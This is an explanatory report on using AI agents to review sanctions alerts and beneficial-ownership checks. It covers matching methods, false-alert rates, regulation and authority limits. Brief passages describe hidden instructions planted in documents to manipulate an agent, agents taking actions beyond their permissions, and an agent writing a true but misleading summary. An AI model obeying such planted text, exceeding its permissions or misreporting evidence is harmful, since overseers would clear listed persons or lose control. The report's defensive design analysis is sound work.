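# Human handoff and accountability for AI agents in sanctions screening and beneficial-ownership checks

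## How screening and ownership checks work, and what an AI agent does in them

Sanctions screening means comparing customers and payments with lists of people, companies and vessels that governments have forbidden others to deal with. The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), part of the US Treasury, keeps the main American list. The United Kingdom, the European Union and the UN Security Council keep their own. The Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation (OFSI), part of HM Treasury, enforces financial sanctions in the UK. A watchlist is any list a firm screens against, and a listed person is a person or company on an official sanctions list. A bank that finds a listed person among its customers generally has to freeze that customer's money and report it.

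Screening is accompanied by a beneficial-ownership check, which looks for the beneficial owner, the natural person who ultimately owns or controls a company or other legal entity. Junior compliance analysts have usually done the routine work in both. Banks and other regulated firms are now giving some of it to AI agents.

The customer and watchlist entry in this example are invented. Abdurrahman Nadir, a Turkish citizen born on 3 May 1981, wants to open an account for his textile company. The watchlist entry names Abd al-Rahman Nadir, also known as Abdalrahman Nadir, born on 5 March 1981 in Mosul.

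### From a name to an alert

The bank first collects Nadir's full name, date of birth, nationality, address and passport, along with the company's registration papers. The *Sanctions Screening Guidance*, issued in January 2019 by the Wolfsberg Group, an association of large international banks, distinguishes two controls that use such data. Customer screening checks the people in a bank's records against the watchlist when the relationship begins, and again whenever the list or the customer's details change (daily, in some banks). Transaction screening checks the parties, banks, ships and free-text fields in a payment, and must happen before the money moves.

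An exact comparison would find no match here, because the entry doesn't contain Nadir's name as his passport spells it. Screening software therefore uses fuzzy matching, which scores how alike two strings of characters are, usually from 0 to 100. When the score reaches a threshold the bank has chosen, the software raises an alert, which indicates only a possible match.

*Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?* (Allen and Hatfield, 2025), a working paper from the US Federal Reserve Board, describes the common methods. The simplest is Levenshtein distance, or edit distance, which is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into another. Turning "abdurrahman nadir" into "abdalrahman nadir" takes two substitutions in 17 characters, so the similarity is 1 − 2/17, or 88 out of 100. With a threshold of 85, the alias raises an alert. The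 entry's main name becomes "abd al rahman nadir" when the software replaces the hyphen with a space. That version is 19 characters long and four edits away, so it scores 79 and would not have raised an alert.

Other methods are designed to fix these weaknesses. Jaro-Winkler counts matching and transposed characters and gives more weight to the beginning of the string. Token sort puts the words in alphabetical order before comparing them, so "Nadir, Abdurrahman" and "Abdurrahman Nadir" come out the same. Token set also treats the words that the two names share separately. OFAC's public *Sanctions List Search Tool* compares both sounds and characters. The user sets the threshold with a slider, and OFAC doesn't recommend a particular value.

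### Why most alerts are false

A high similarity score is weak evidence that two names belong to the same party. Allen and Hatfield's test data include Mellat Insurance Company, a plausible variant of that name ("Mellat Ins. Co.") and a plausible name for a different company ("Mellot Insurance Corp."). Plain edit distance scores the variant 54 and the different company 79. Expanding the abbreviations first raises the variant's score, but Mellot still differs from Mellat by only one letter. Across their 260 organisation names and 429 street addresses, the fuzzy methods gave true variants and similar-looking non-matches much the same average scores. A bank that sets its threshold low enough to catch the variants will therefore also flag non-matches.

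Names in other scripts make this harder, because an Arabic or Russian name can be spelled several ways in Latin letters. Lists include some of these variants, but cannot hold them all. An entry in OFAC's *Counter Terrorism and Iran-related Designations; Counter Narcotics Designations Removals* (2026), for example, gives one man's surname as both Ghasempour and Ghasempur, next to the Arabic. In *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?*, Huyut (2026), who works at a Turkish bank, tested how many listed people a search finds when their names are spelled differently. He turned people on the UK and EU lists into synthetic customers and ran a fuzzy search with a threshold of 85. The search found every listed person who appeared under the exact listed name, 90.5% of those with a Cyrillic name in Turkish romanisation, and only 69% of those with an Arabic-origin name in Turkish spelling (Abdurrahman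 for Abd al-Rahman, for example). A second search with embeddings, which represent names as numbers so that similar names lie close together, raised the last two shares to 96% and 74%. The remaining matches produce no alert, so neither a person nor an AI agent reviews them.

Screening also produces many false alerts because it looks for a few people in a large population. Huyut describes a search over hundreds of thousands of customers against thousands of listed persons, many of whom have common given names and several aliases. Suppose a bank has 500,000 customers, of whom five are listed persons, and its software raises an alert on all five and on 1% of the others. The bank now has about 5,000 alerts, and 99.9% of them are false. These numbers are invented, but any such screen will produce similar ones.

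An alert is also hard to dismiss when the list entry contains little more than a name. Some older US entries lack a date of birth or other identifiers that OFAC now routinely supplies. The US Treasury explained this in *Treasury Announces Second Round of Sanctions Removals, Updates in Modernization Initiative*, when it removed 84 names in 2026 and improved the details of 22 other entries.

### Level 1 and level 2

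Level 1 is the first review, which clears the obvious non-matches. An analyst compares the customer's details with the list entry, then either clears the alert (closes it as not a match) or escalates it (passes it, still undecided, to someone with more authority).

A written policy sets how much evidence an analyst needs to clear an alert. The 291-word policy in Huyut's experiment allows clearing on either of two grounds. The first is a date of birth that is incompatible with every date on the entry. A swapped day and month, a year that is off by one, or a single wrong digit in the day does not count as incompatible. The second is a name that differs from every name and alias on the entry. A variant spelling, a transliteration, a changed word order or a dropped part does not count as a different name. A difference in nationality alone is not enough. Alerts that meet neither ground go to level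 2.

Nadir's date of birth, 03/05/1981, has the same digits as the listed one, 05/03/1981, with the day and month swapped. His first name is the Turkish spelling of the listed name. An analyst in a hurry could clear the alert because the dates look different, but under this policy the analyst has to escalate it.

At Level 2, the investigator looks more deeply into what remains and can gather more evidence. In guidance revised on 9 September 2026, OFAC suggests asking the parties for papers such as a birth certificate, a driver's licence or corporate registration documents, and comparing everything in them with the full list entry. For a well-known figure, press photographs may settle the question. If the firm can reasonably determine that the match is not valid, it may go ahead. OFAC does not confirm or rule out matches itself, so the firm makes the decision. Some banks add what the Wolfsberg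 Group calls a four-eye review, in which a second person must approve the first one's decision.

If Nadir's passport number and birthplace (Gaziantep) both differ from those on the entry, and his birth certificate confirms the May date, the investigator releases the application and writes down the reasons. The bank may then put him on what OFAC calls a "false hit list" so that the same entry does not stop him at the next screening.

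If the details agree, the bank has a true match. A bank subject to US law then checks whether a licence or exemption covers the transaction. If neither does, the bank blocks the property by freezing it in a separate account, or rejects the transaction if the law prohibits it but no blocked person has an interest in it. OFAC's *Introduction to the Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2026) sets a deadline of 10 business days for reporting to OFAC and requires the bank to keep records for 10 years.

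### What an ownership check adds

So far the bank has screened Nadir but doesn't know who owns his company. Suppose the company register shows that he holds 40% of the shares and a holding company in another country holds 60%. The analyst has to find out who owns the holding company and, if that owner is another company, who owns it, until the chain ends in natural persons. To do this, the analyst uses registry extracts, shareholder lists and sometimes a letter to the customer, and the documents may be old or contradict one another.

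The Wolfsberg Group counts beneficial owners among the parties a bank should compare with the watchlist. After an ownership check, the case therefore returns to the start of the process so the bank can screen every person the analyst found.

The result can also change the company's own sanctions status. OFAC treats an entity as blocked if blocked persons own half or more of it, directly or indirectly, even when the entity's name is on no list. If a listed person owned all of the holding company, Nadir's firm would be under US sanctions, even though name searches on the firm and on Nadir would have found no match. Fuzzy matching would not help, however well the bank tuned it, because neither name is on a list.

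### Two errors and strict liability

A miss occurs when the software raises no alert on a listed person, or when it does and a reviewer clears the alert. A false alert is an alert on someone who is not the listed person. False alerts take up reviewers' time and delay customers, and a reviewer who wrongly confirms one can freeze the wrong person's money until that person obtains a licence to release it.

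Measuring misses as a share of cleared alerts can make them look rarer than they are. Suppose reviewers at the bank with 5,000 false alerts and five true ones clear all the false alerts and one of the true ones. About one in 5,000 cleared alerts is then a miss, but the miss rate, the share of listed persons whom the bank missed, is one in five.

In a British case from 2023, a person under UK sanctions got past both the screening software and a reviewer. According to OFSI's penalty notice, *Imposition of Monetary Penalty*, the person opened an account on 6 February at Halifax, a division of Bank of Scotland. The passport omitted the middle name and spelled the name differently from the sanctions list, with a few changed or added letters, as is common when people transliterate Russian. The sanctions screen raised no alert. A separate screen for politically exposed persons (people whose public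 positions carry a higher risk of corruption) raised one the next day because the bank had bought a more detailed list for that screen, which included the variant spelling.

A reviewer picked up that alert on 20 February and found that the customer had been under sanctions, but wrongly concluded that the UK, as well as the EU, had since removed the name. The software had failed earlier, but the reviewer made this mistake with the answer already on the screen. The bank's procedures contained no explicit instruction to escalate every possible sanctions connection, and the account stayed open for four more days. By then the bank had processed 24 payments worth £77,383.39, for which OFSI later imposed a penalty of £160,000. OFSI listed "Automation is not a safety net" among its lessons in *Sanctions compliance in practice* (2026), and told firms to make sure that front-line staff know when to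 escalate, whom to contact and how.

OFSI did not have to prove that anyone at the bank meant to break the law. Most American sanctions rules impose civil penalties under strict liability, which means the regulator need not prove intent or negligence. British civil penalties have worked the same way since 15 June 2022, according to WilmerHale's *A New Era of Enforcement in UK Sanctions* (2026). Regulators still consider the quality of a firm's controls when they decide how to respond to a breach.

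### What makes a system an agent

A matching score is a number that software computes from two pieces of data, and it can be very misleading. OpenSanctions' *How LLMs are changing screening* (2026) gives an example from the organization's open database of sanctions targets and politicians. Two Austrian records described deputy municipal council members with the same job title, and their similarity score was 0.97 out of 1. One member sat in the village of Schlins and the other in the village of Schruns. A language model read the descriptions and correctly treated the members as two different people.

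In this report, an AI agent is a language model that retrieves records, uses tools, judges evidence and may act on a case. An agent handling Nadir's alert could use a score as one input. It could also open the passport scan, read the whole list entry, notice the swapped day and month, and query the company register about the holding company. It could then write up its reasons and either close the alert or escalate it.

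Language models also fill smaller roles in this field, and most published tests cover those roles. Allen and Hatfield gave their models two strings and asked for a number from 0 to 100, which makes the model a more capable fuzzy matcher. Huyut's models received the policy, the customer record and the list entry, and returned a decision with a reason. That is a level 1 review, but the model looks nothing up and has no access to the account. Results from either kind of test apply only partly to a full agent, which can also fail at searching or acting.

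An agent can misunderstand or be manipulated by the text it reads, which other people wrote. OpenSanctions runs two models on each pair of records that might be duplicates. One decides whether they match, the other looks for reasons to doubt that decision, and the pair goes to a person if the models disagree. OpenSanctions reports that the models have had trouble with the idea that a defence minister can later become prime minister. It also expects that someone will eventually publish an official-looking biography with hidden instructions to the model, a trick that doesn't work on a string comparison because it doesn't follow instructions.

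The harm from such a mistake depends on what the agent may do next. An authority limit is a written and technically enforced bound on what an agent may decide or do without a person. Anything beyond that limit requires a handoff, which is the transfer of the case to a person, along with the evidence, the open question and the deadline. For Nadir, the file might include both birth dates, the passport scan, the question of whether a birth certificate confirms the May date, and a note that a supplier's payment is due on Friday.

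There are three main positions on where to set the limit. Some would have a person confirm every decision the agent proposes. Others would let the agent close alerts by itself within set limits and pass the rest to a person. A third group would divide each decision. Deterministic rules (software rules that always give the same answer for the same data) would compare details such as birth dates, a model would handle questions of judgment such as name variants, and people would decide the doubtful cases.

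## The case for a human confirming every decision

People who want a human to confirm every decision would still give the agent most of the work. It would find and compare the records, write up the evidence, and recommend that the bank clear or escalate the alert. The case would stay open until an analyst read the file and decided.

Supporters of human confirmation argue that approving a listed person exposes a bank to far more legal trouble than delaying an innocent one, so they want someone to review each alert before it closes. They add that bank staff already answer for these decisions, and would continue to do so if an agent only made recommendations. They also doubt that human judgment causes the delays. Stan Szwalbenest, who runs the financial crime business at the banking software company FIS, blames evidence scattered across many systems and the habit of treating every alert alike.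 If he is right, a bank can automate the search for evidence and let staff keep making the decisions.

### An agent that can only recommend

FIS has built an agent on this plan with Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. BMO and Amalgamated Bank were already involved in its development when FIS announced it in May 2026. Any US-based bank has been able to buy it since October 2026, according to The Paypers (2026), and Amalgamated is now deploying it. FIS presents it as a tool for money-laundering alerts, which monitoring software raises on unusual transactions. The FIS agent therefore shows how human confirmation can work in practice, but not how well an agent judges a sanctions match.

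When an alert arrives, the agent first works out what is normal for that customer from the customer's type, past activity and expected behaviour. FIS wants it to distinguish, for example, a seasonal rise in cash deposits from deposits deliberately kept below the federal reporting threshold. The agent then gathers evidence, writes a summary in which every statement links to its source, such as an account record or a cheque image, and recommends a decision with reasons. An analyst must explicitly confirm each case before it closes, and the system logs the recommendation, the reasoning and the analyst's final decision for auditors and regulators. FinTech Global's *FIS taps Anthropic to automate AML with AI agents* (2026) quotes Jonathan Pelosi, Anthropic's head of financial services, as saying that "every decision stays with the investigator".

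The links help an analyst catch a summary that is true but misleading. Suppose a similar agent handled the alert on Abdurrahman Nadir, whose birth date matches the listed man's except that the day and month are swapped. The agent writes "the dates of birth differ", which is true, and recommends clearing the alert. An analyst who follows the links to the passport and the list entry can see the swap within seconds, but one who reads only the summary will probably agree with it. Links are less help when the agent leaves something out. If the entry had a second date of birth that the summary didn't mention, the analyst would have to read the whole entry to find it.

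Amalgamated Bank projects that the agent will cut level 1 review time by more than 90% and level 2 investigation time by about 98%. It also expects the narrative of a suspicious activity report, which US banks file with the government, to take more than 80% less time to write. The bank based these figures on a comparison of its present process with what it expects the agent to do, not on measurements from live use.

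The projected time savings are also hard to reconcile with FIS's own account of how analysts spend their time. FIS cites an estimate by the software company AnChain.AI that analysts spend 40% to 60% of an investigation assembling data. Even if the agent did all of the assembling, the bank could save 90% of the time only by cutting the rest, when analysts think about the data, by at least three-quarters. Some of that cut may be reasonable, because the agent also drafts the analysis, and the estimate may not fit Amalgamated. But much of the projected saving would have to come from the work this design is meant to leave to people.

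### Written procedures as the agent's instructions

Sardine's *The Agentic Oversight Framework* applies the same idea to sanctions alerts and identity checks. Sardine sells fraud and compliance software, and its figures come from its own clients.

A bank using the framework starts with its standard operating procedures, the written instructions its analysts already follow. It can give the model the complete documents or ask compliance officers to annotate a sample of past reviews with the reasons for each decision. Sardine calls the result, an agent with one defined task, an "Automated Resolution Pathway". The bank tests the pathway on old cases, then runs it in "shadow mode" alongside compliance officers doing the same work. After that, the agent can start making recommendations on live cases.

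A pathway built on the policy in Huyut's experiment, for example, should lead the agent to recommend escalating Nadir's alert. The compliance officer would receive the recommendation with a short explanation, links to the data and a summary of the agent's steps, and could accept it, reject it or investigate further. Sardine wants the log to include every screen the agent opened, every other model it consulted, and who reviewed the recommendation and when.

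Sardine compares having a human confirm an agent's decisions to the four-eye review that banks already use. But if the agent replaces the first reviewer, only one of the two reviews is done by a human, and that officer has to catch the agent's mistakes without a colleague's opinion to compare.

Sardine reports that agents at several institutions resolved more than 98% of identity-check cases on average, but only about 55% of harder ones such as sanctions alerts and negative news. The rest went to human reviewers. At one client, a card programme, customers' wait for a decision fell from 20 days to about two minutes. Compliance officers there checked the agent's recommendations and agreed with all of its approvals and 90% of its refusals.

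Sardine's method cannot establish its conclusion that the agent let in no bad actors, because the officers checked the agent's answers instead of deciding each case independently. If the agent and the officer both missed a listed person, the case would count as a correct approval.

Sardine, too, leaves room for people to confirm fewer cases over time. It advises banks to start with the agent as a "copilot" and, once the compliance team trusts it, to consider letting it decide some lower-risk alerts while an officer checks a sample. The months of confirming every recommendation would then also test whether the agent can be trusted with those alerts.

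### What EU law reserves for people

In the European Union, some decisions will need a person whatever the compliance team thinks of the agent. The new anti-money-laundering regulation, number 2024/1624, applies from 10 July 2027. Article 76(5), as published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, lets firms use automated processes and AI systems to make decisions, but it requires "meaningful human intervention" in any decision:

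- to enter into a business relationship with a customer, or to refuse to enter into or maintain one (the wording on "maintain" is ambiguous, as explained below);
- to carry out or refuse an occasional transaction, meaning one outside a continuing business relationship;
- to increase or decrease the customer due diligence measures, which are the checks on who a customer is, who owns it and what risk it presents.

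The article also limits the data the system may process to what the firm obtained under the regulation's chapter on customer due diligence, so an agent may not search freely. This limit applies even to decisions that don't need a person.

Customers gain the right to obtain an explanation of the decision and to challenge it. If a bank refused Nadir an account because its agent wrongly matched him to the listed man, he could ask why and dispute the refusal. These rights do not cover reports of suspicious activity to the authorities, which the regulation generally forbids a bank to disclose to the customer.

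These rights matter most to people whose names resemble those on the lists. Privacy First (2026), a Dutch campaign group, argues that anti-money-laundering checks in the Netherlands have led to widespread discrimination, including against people with foreign-sounding names. The group wants to ban automated risk profiling in this field, which goes much further than requiring human confirmation.

It is less clear how much a person must do for the intervention to be "meaningful". Its stated purpose is to ensure "the accuracy and appropriateness" of the decision, which an analyst can hardly do without the evidence, time and authority to overrule the agent. For AI-generated information that firms share with one another, the regulation requires only "adequate human oversight" of the process, and a manager can oversee a process by checking samples. Sampling is much harder to reconcile with a rule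 about "any decision" to open an account, so Sardine's later stage would probably not be lawful in the EU if the agent's decision admitted the customer.

### Whether clearing an alert counts

Article 76(5) does not mention alerts. Whether a person must confirm a level 1 clearance therefore depends on what the clearance leads to.

Clearing an alert on a new customer may lead straight to an account. If the alert is the only thing holding up Nadir's application, clearing it amounts to accepting him, and a person needs to make that decision. The bank might instead let the agent clear the alert and have an officer approve the application afterwards, but an officer who sees only the words "screening passed" cannot judge the hardest question in the file. It is safer to show the officer the alert and the evidence for clearing it.

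It is less clear whether a person is needed when a nightly check raises an alert on an existing customer. The article covers a decision "to enter or refuse to enter into or maintain a business relationship". If "maintain" goes with "refuse to", a person is needed only when the bank ends the relationship. But the phrase could also cover a decision to keep the customer, which might include clearing the alert. The narrower reading seems more natural, since clearing an alert usually changes nothing. Clearing an alert on an account holder's payment doesn't obviously fall under the article either, because such a payment isn't an occasional transaction.

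That leaves changes to due diligence. The *EMA response to Consultation Paper on the Draft Guidelines on ongoing monitoring* (2026), from the Electronic Money Association, a trade body for payment firms, ties name screening to Article 20(1)(d), part of the article that sets out the due diligence measures. Clearing an alert completes one of those measures without changing the scope of the checks, though escalating the alert and asking for a birth certificate arguably widens it.

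In June 2026, the EU's Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) published draft guidance on a related question, with a final version planned for the last quarter of the year. AMLA's *Consultation on the draft Guidelines on ongoing monitoring of a business relationship* (2026) covers how firms keep customer information up to date and watch for suspicious activity under Article 26. According to *AMLA publishes draft guidelines on ongoing monitoring under Article 26(5) AMLR*, a summary by the law firm CMS, the draft would let firms close cases automatically only where automated analysis finds nothing suspicious or unusual and no other material sign of money laundering or terrorist financing. The draft also calls for effective human oversight of advanced tools "where appropriate", according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *AMLA consults on draft guidelines on ongoing monitoring of business relationships*.

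A sanctions match differs from an unusual transaction, and guidelines under Article 26 cannot settle the meaning of Article 76. But AMLA would probably not describe automatic closing if it thought the regulation required a person for every alert. Some in the industry read the rules more strictly. In RegTech Analyst's *EU’s AMLA sets stage for AML compliance overhaul*, the software vendor Napier AI says that sanctions screening must retain human oversight. That may be sensible policy, but Article 76(5) reserves particular decisions for people, and screening as such is not one of them. The legal argument for requiring human confirmation is strong when a firm opens an account but weak when it clears a routine alert on an existing customer.

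### When confirmation becomes a formality

The main objection to having a person confirm every decision is that there are too many to check properly. František Nonnemann, a compliance consultant, writes in *How the EU's new AML regulation will change personal data processing* that manual review of every customer or transaction is no longer realistic for large financial institutions. In *How agentic AI can change the way banks fight financial crime*, the consultancy McKinsey recommends reserving people for exceptions, oversight and coaching. They would typically intervene in less than 15% to 20% of cases, and each would supervise 20 or more agents.

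McKinsey says, based on its own consulting experience, that AI tools that only support investigators raise productivity by 15% to 20%, while agents that handle whole tasks raise it by 200% to 2,000%. Amalgamated Bank projects a 90% cut in review time, which would let the same staff handle ten times as many alerts. That 900% gain falls in McKinsey's second range, even though the bank's analysts will confirm every case. A bank could achieve it only if each confirmation took very little time.

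Sardine says manually reviewing a sanctions alert takes five to ten minutes, so a 90% cut would leave 30 to 60 seconds. At the invented bank with 5,000 false alerts and five true ones, an analyst would correctly approve about a thousand clearances for every listed person. By then the analyst has good reason to trust the agent, and a clearance it gets wrong may look no different from the rest. Sardine also says that reviewers make mistakes through tiredness and "numbness" from repetitive work. Experiments can measure how often reviewers miss an agent's errors, but the reviewer at Halifax made a mistake without any agent involved.

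Supporters of confirmation can reply that a quick review can still be careful. Finding the passport and the list entry used to take minutes, but once somebody has found them, comparing the two dates takes seconds. Supporters also point to the log, because Sardine says that having an officer rule on every recommendation lets the bank calculate the agent's accuracy at any time, and that a separate system warns its engineers when that accuracy starts to change.

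The first part of the reply is persuasive for alerts that depend on one or two plain facts. The second part is flawed because Sardine treats the officer's decision as the correct answer, so an officer who approves everything without reading it would give the agent a perfect score. High agreement could mean that the agent is very good or that the officer has stopped checking, and the log would look much the same in both cases.

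Sardine also proposes letting the officer decide first and using the agent to check the officer's work, which avoids some of this trouble. The officer then has no recommendation to rely on, and any disagreements between the two become visible. This saves little labour, however, since a person still does the full review. A bank that keeps the usual order could ask a second analyst to decide some of the same alerts without seeing the agent's answer, though this would take up some of the time the agent had saved.

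## The case for letting agents close alerts within set limits

Some banks and vendors see little point in having a person confirm every clearance. They would define in writing which alerts count as easy, let the agent close those by itself, and have people check a sample afterwards. Analysts would still handle all other alerts. Several vendors already sell this as a setting. Help Net Security's *Sigma360 AI Investigator Agent reduces manual reviews* (2025) describes an agent that either recommends a decision or closes the alert, as the customer prefers. WorkFusion's *Understanding How AI Works to Transform Sanctions Screening Alert Review* describes two options the vendor offers, a four-eye check and "straight through processing", in which false alerts close without a reviewer.

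### Why let an agent close anything

The argument starts from the high share of alerts that are false. *WorkFusion's AI Agents* (Katkov, 2025), a brief from the research firm Celent, puts it at 95% to 99% for compliance alerts. SymphonyAI's *Guide to AI for Sanctions Screening* gives up to 97% for sanctions alerts, and WorkFusion (2025) gives 99% for most banks. These estimates aren't independent, because SymphonyAI and WorkFusion sell software to clear such alerts and Katkov worked from a WorkFusion briefing. But the example of the invented bank with 5,000 false alerts and five true ones showed why we should expect figures of about that size.

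Reviewing all these alerts takes staff that many firms lack. Katkov reports that 22% of North American banks and financial technology firms say they are understaffed, and only 26% are happy with their staffing. When staff spend hours on obvious non-matches, they have less time to investigate cases such as a holding company with no visible owner.

People who review alerts also get used to finding nothing. Retail Banker International's *5 ways AI is transforming financial crime compliance*, an opinion piece, calls this "false positive conditioning" and attributes nearly all the OFAC violations its author has seen to human mistakes. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because most mistakes will be human as long as people make nearly all the decisions.

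False alerts delay legitimate customers' payments. If Abdurrahman Nadir is not the listed man, his supplier goes unpaid for as long as his alert sits in a queue, and people whose names resemble listed names will face such delays repeatedly. Chartis Research's *The third era of alert adjudication*, written jointly with the vendor Silent Eight, attributes both backlogs and missed alerts to manual review. Delays are a bigger problem for real-time payments, which should arrive before an analyst could open the file.

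The best argument for this position is that human confirmation can become a reflex. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft whose first author is a former acting head of the US national bank regulator, sorts agents into tiers of autonomy by how people actually use them. If the approval log shows that reviewers accept everything by reflex, the agent counts as one that handles the whole task, whatever its settings. That bank already has an agent closing alerts, but without the limits it would have designed for one. Hsu and colleagues add that a system with no human approval and a well-tested way of stopping safely may be less dangerous than one that relies on an inattentive person. They argue from engineering and general research on automation, not from measurements of sanctions alerts.

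However, most of the agent's mistakes would go unchecked. The models Huyut tested let through about 2% of the listed people whom a rule applying the same policy had escalated, and he concluded that a human should review the models' clearances. The case for closing alerts automatically therefore depends on evidence about what agents miss and on how well the limits contain those misses.

### What SymphonyAI and WorkFusion report

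SymphonyAI's *90% reduction in manual effort* (2026) describes a proof of concept, a trial before live use, at an unnamed large US financial institution. The agents followed the client's policies. They gathered public information about the sender, the receiver and the listed party, and wrote a decision with links to their sources. When they couldn't find enough evidence, they passed the case to a person.

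SymphonyAI reports that false positives fell by 99% and manual effort by 90%, and that the agents agreed with investigators in over 98% of cases. Fifty agents running in parallel handled more than 300 alerts an hour, so each agent took about ten minutes per alert. Manual research could take 100 minutes or more.

The company does not disclose how many alerts it tested, how many were true matches, or how many listed persons the agents cleared. Without those numbers, the other figures are weak evidence of safety. An agent that closed every alert at the invented bank would agree with careful investigators 99.9% of the time and miss all five listed people. The agent trial has no figure for the share of true positives kept, but SymphonyAI publishes one for a different product, an "overlay" that scores possible matches. In its guide, the company claims that the overlay kept 100% of true positives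 and removed 91.8% of false ones, but it does not give the number of true positives.

SymphonyAI's *Intelligent sanctions screening built for today's complex risk environment* lists the trial's four results as achievements "in production environments" and refers readers to the case study. But in the case study, the client only intends to deploy the agents in live systems.

WorkFusion's *Streamline Sanctions Screening Alert Review* claims its agents handle 50% to 70% of level 1 hits. Katkov repeats that range for name screening and gives 60% to 80% for payments, with WorkFusion as the source of both. On the same page, WorkFusion also says its agents automate "up to 100%" of the work, one agent takes on 80% of false positives, and another resolves 70% of them. These figures may all be accurate if they measure different things, but a buyer can't tell which one measures alerts closed without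 a person.

WorkFusion doesn't give a miss rate either. Katkov treats the company's growing list of bank clients as a good sign that its technology works, but Celent relied on the company's briefing and did no further checks. Automation rates also depend partly on the settings a bank chooses. Katkov notes that clients of WorkFusion's news-screening agent can adjust the confidence level required for them to accept its decision. A bank that lowers such a threshold will automate more alerts and may well miss more people.

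Live use hasn't filled the gap. Starling Bank in the UK now has an agent that investigates transaction-monitoring alerts and reaches a decision within 17 seconds. According to The Paypers' *Starling Bank deploys AI agent for AML alerts* (2026), the bank hasn't disclosed its alert volumes or how far people review the agent's decisions.

### Which actions to allow

Nobody has published a reliable miss rate for these products, so a bank has to decide what the agent may do knowing it might be wrong. Hsu and colleagues rank actions by how hard they are to undo. Reading a record changes nothing, closing a case is "semi-reversible", a message to a customer is hard to take back, and moving funds or filing a report is irreversible. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (Han, 2026) instead ranks how much authority the agent has, from assisting, to recommending, to acting with approval, to acting autonomously.

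The table below combines the two ideas. It is a design synthesis, not a published standard, and some cells are a matter of judgment.

| Action | Act alone | Act and be sampled | Propose only | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read records | Records the case needs | – | – | Unrelated customers' records |
| Request documents | Extracts from public registers | Standard requests to the customer, in approved wording | Any other request | Requests that reveal a suspicion |
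| Clear an alert | – | Alerts inside every limit | Alerts outside any limit; new customers in the EU | Alerts that a person has escalated |
| Change a risk rating | – | – | All changes | – |
| Release a payment | – | Payments under a value cap, with every alert on them cleared | Larger payments | Payments with an open alert |
| Freeze assets | – | – | All freezes, with any payment on hold meanwhile | – |
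| File a report | – | – | Drafts | Submission |
| Contact the customer | – | – | Drafts | Sending anything except a standard document request |

The first row follows the principle of least privilege, which Hsu and colleagues include among their controls and which gives an agent only the access its task requires. The row on clearing alerts goes further than they do, since their example of an alert-triage agent may only recommend and does not cover sanctions evasion. They also describe a trade-surveillance agent that closes low-scoring alerts with written reasons and escalates the rest, and the table applies that pattern to sanctions. The exception for new customers comes from Article 76(5) of the EU regulation.

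A customer's risk rating usually determines how closely the bank checks them, and the same article reserves changes to those checks for people. Changing a rating may therefore not be harmless, even though anyone can change it back.

Releasing payments is the most debatable permission, because reviewing a sample may reveal a bad release but won't bring the money back. However, Katkov reports that WorkFusion's sanctions agent can already run without review on high-volume digital payments, where a person could hardly keep up. A bank should also check whether a payment leaves automatically when its last alert closes, because an agent allowed to clear alerts could then also release money.

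The triage agent in Hsu and colleagues' example may draft a narrative, but it may not freeze accounts, file reports or contact customers. The table keeps those bans and lets the agent prepare the work. The row on document requests is based only on the judgment that a fixed form letter is safer than a message the model writes.

### Drawing the limits

An agent may clear an alert only if it falls within every limit. Chartis and Silent Eight explain that a single combined score is a poor substitute because averaging many factors can hide one serious warning.

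**Customer risk.** The bank can restrict the agent to alerts on existing customers that the bank rates as low risk. The rating should come from the bank's own records. The agent can't change ratings, so it can't widen its own authority.

Hsu and colleagues list caps on transaction value, volume and velocity (how quickly transactions follow one another). All three matter because a person can split a large payment into small ones. In the Halifax case, the 24 payments averaged about £3,200, so a cap of £5,000 per payment would probably have let most of them through. A value cap limits the sum at stake, but a small payment to a listed person can still be a breach.

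Giving the agent more freedom with alerts from the screen for politically exposed persons than with sanctions alerts seems natural, but any mention of sanctions in the file should send the case to a person. The limit has to depend on the file as well as on which screen raised the alert, because the alert on the sanctioned customer at Halifax came from the political screen.

The bank might set a **data completeness** limit that requires a full date of birth on both records, plus one more identifier such as a passport number or birthplace. Fewer alerts would then close automatically. Davies' *Secondary Sanctions Screening Whitepaper* (2026), from a consultancy, explains that missing birth dates and weak identifiers force screening software to match too broadly, and cites industry research that attributes 20% to 40% of avoidable alerts to poor data. A strict completeness limit would send those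 false alerts back to people.

Nadir's alert would pass the completeness limit if both records held a full birth date and a birthplace. When he applies for an account, the limit on customer risk stops the agent from closing the alert, because the bank hasn't rated him yet. Suppose the bank accepts him and rates him as low risk, and a year later a small payment raises the same alert. None of these limits would prevent an agent from reading the swapped day and month as two different dates and clearing the alert. That error is harmless if he is the innocent Nadir, but otherwise the bank misses a sanctioned person. The limits reduce how often the agent can be wrong and how much harm a mistake can do, but they don't check its reasoning.

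### Enforcing the limits in software

A bank should write all of these limits into the agent's prompt, the instructions the model receives with each task, so that the agent wastes less time attempting actions it isn't allowed to take. But a model can misread a prompt, and hidden instructions in a web page or document may override it. Permissions avoid this problem. If the agent's login has no function for releasing payments, the agent cannot release one, whatever instructions it receives. Hsu and colleagues call this "no-tool-available design".

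When the agent may take an action only under certain conditions, a separate program has to check each request before it reaches the bank's systems. If the agent asks to clear an alert, the program looks up the customer's rating, the payment's value, the list entry and the number of alerts the agent has closed that day. It then either clears the alert or sends the request to an analyst as a proposal, and records which it did. The program must take these facts from the bank's databases. If it relied on the agent's own summary, a mistake in the summary would also defeat the limit.

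In July 2026, Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, published a framework of this kind with financial firms. Fintech News Singapore describes it as a way to authorise an agent's actions, trigger human review and record decisions before the agent acts. It is aimed at agents that act on their own because they work at a speed "beyond practical human intervention", according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents*. Banks have no duty to follow the framework, which is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026).

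Permissions can fail too. Hsu and colleagues give the example of an agent whose policy allows only read access but whose login can also write. They also warn that a group of agents could together do something that no single agent has permission to do. For example, one might retrieve data, another prepare a transaction and a third submit it. The bank therefore has to test the live system as a whole, by asking it to do forbidden things and checking that it can't.

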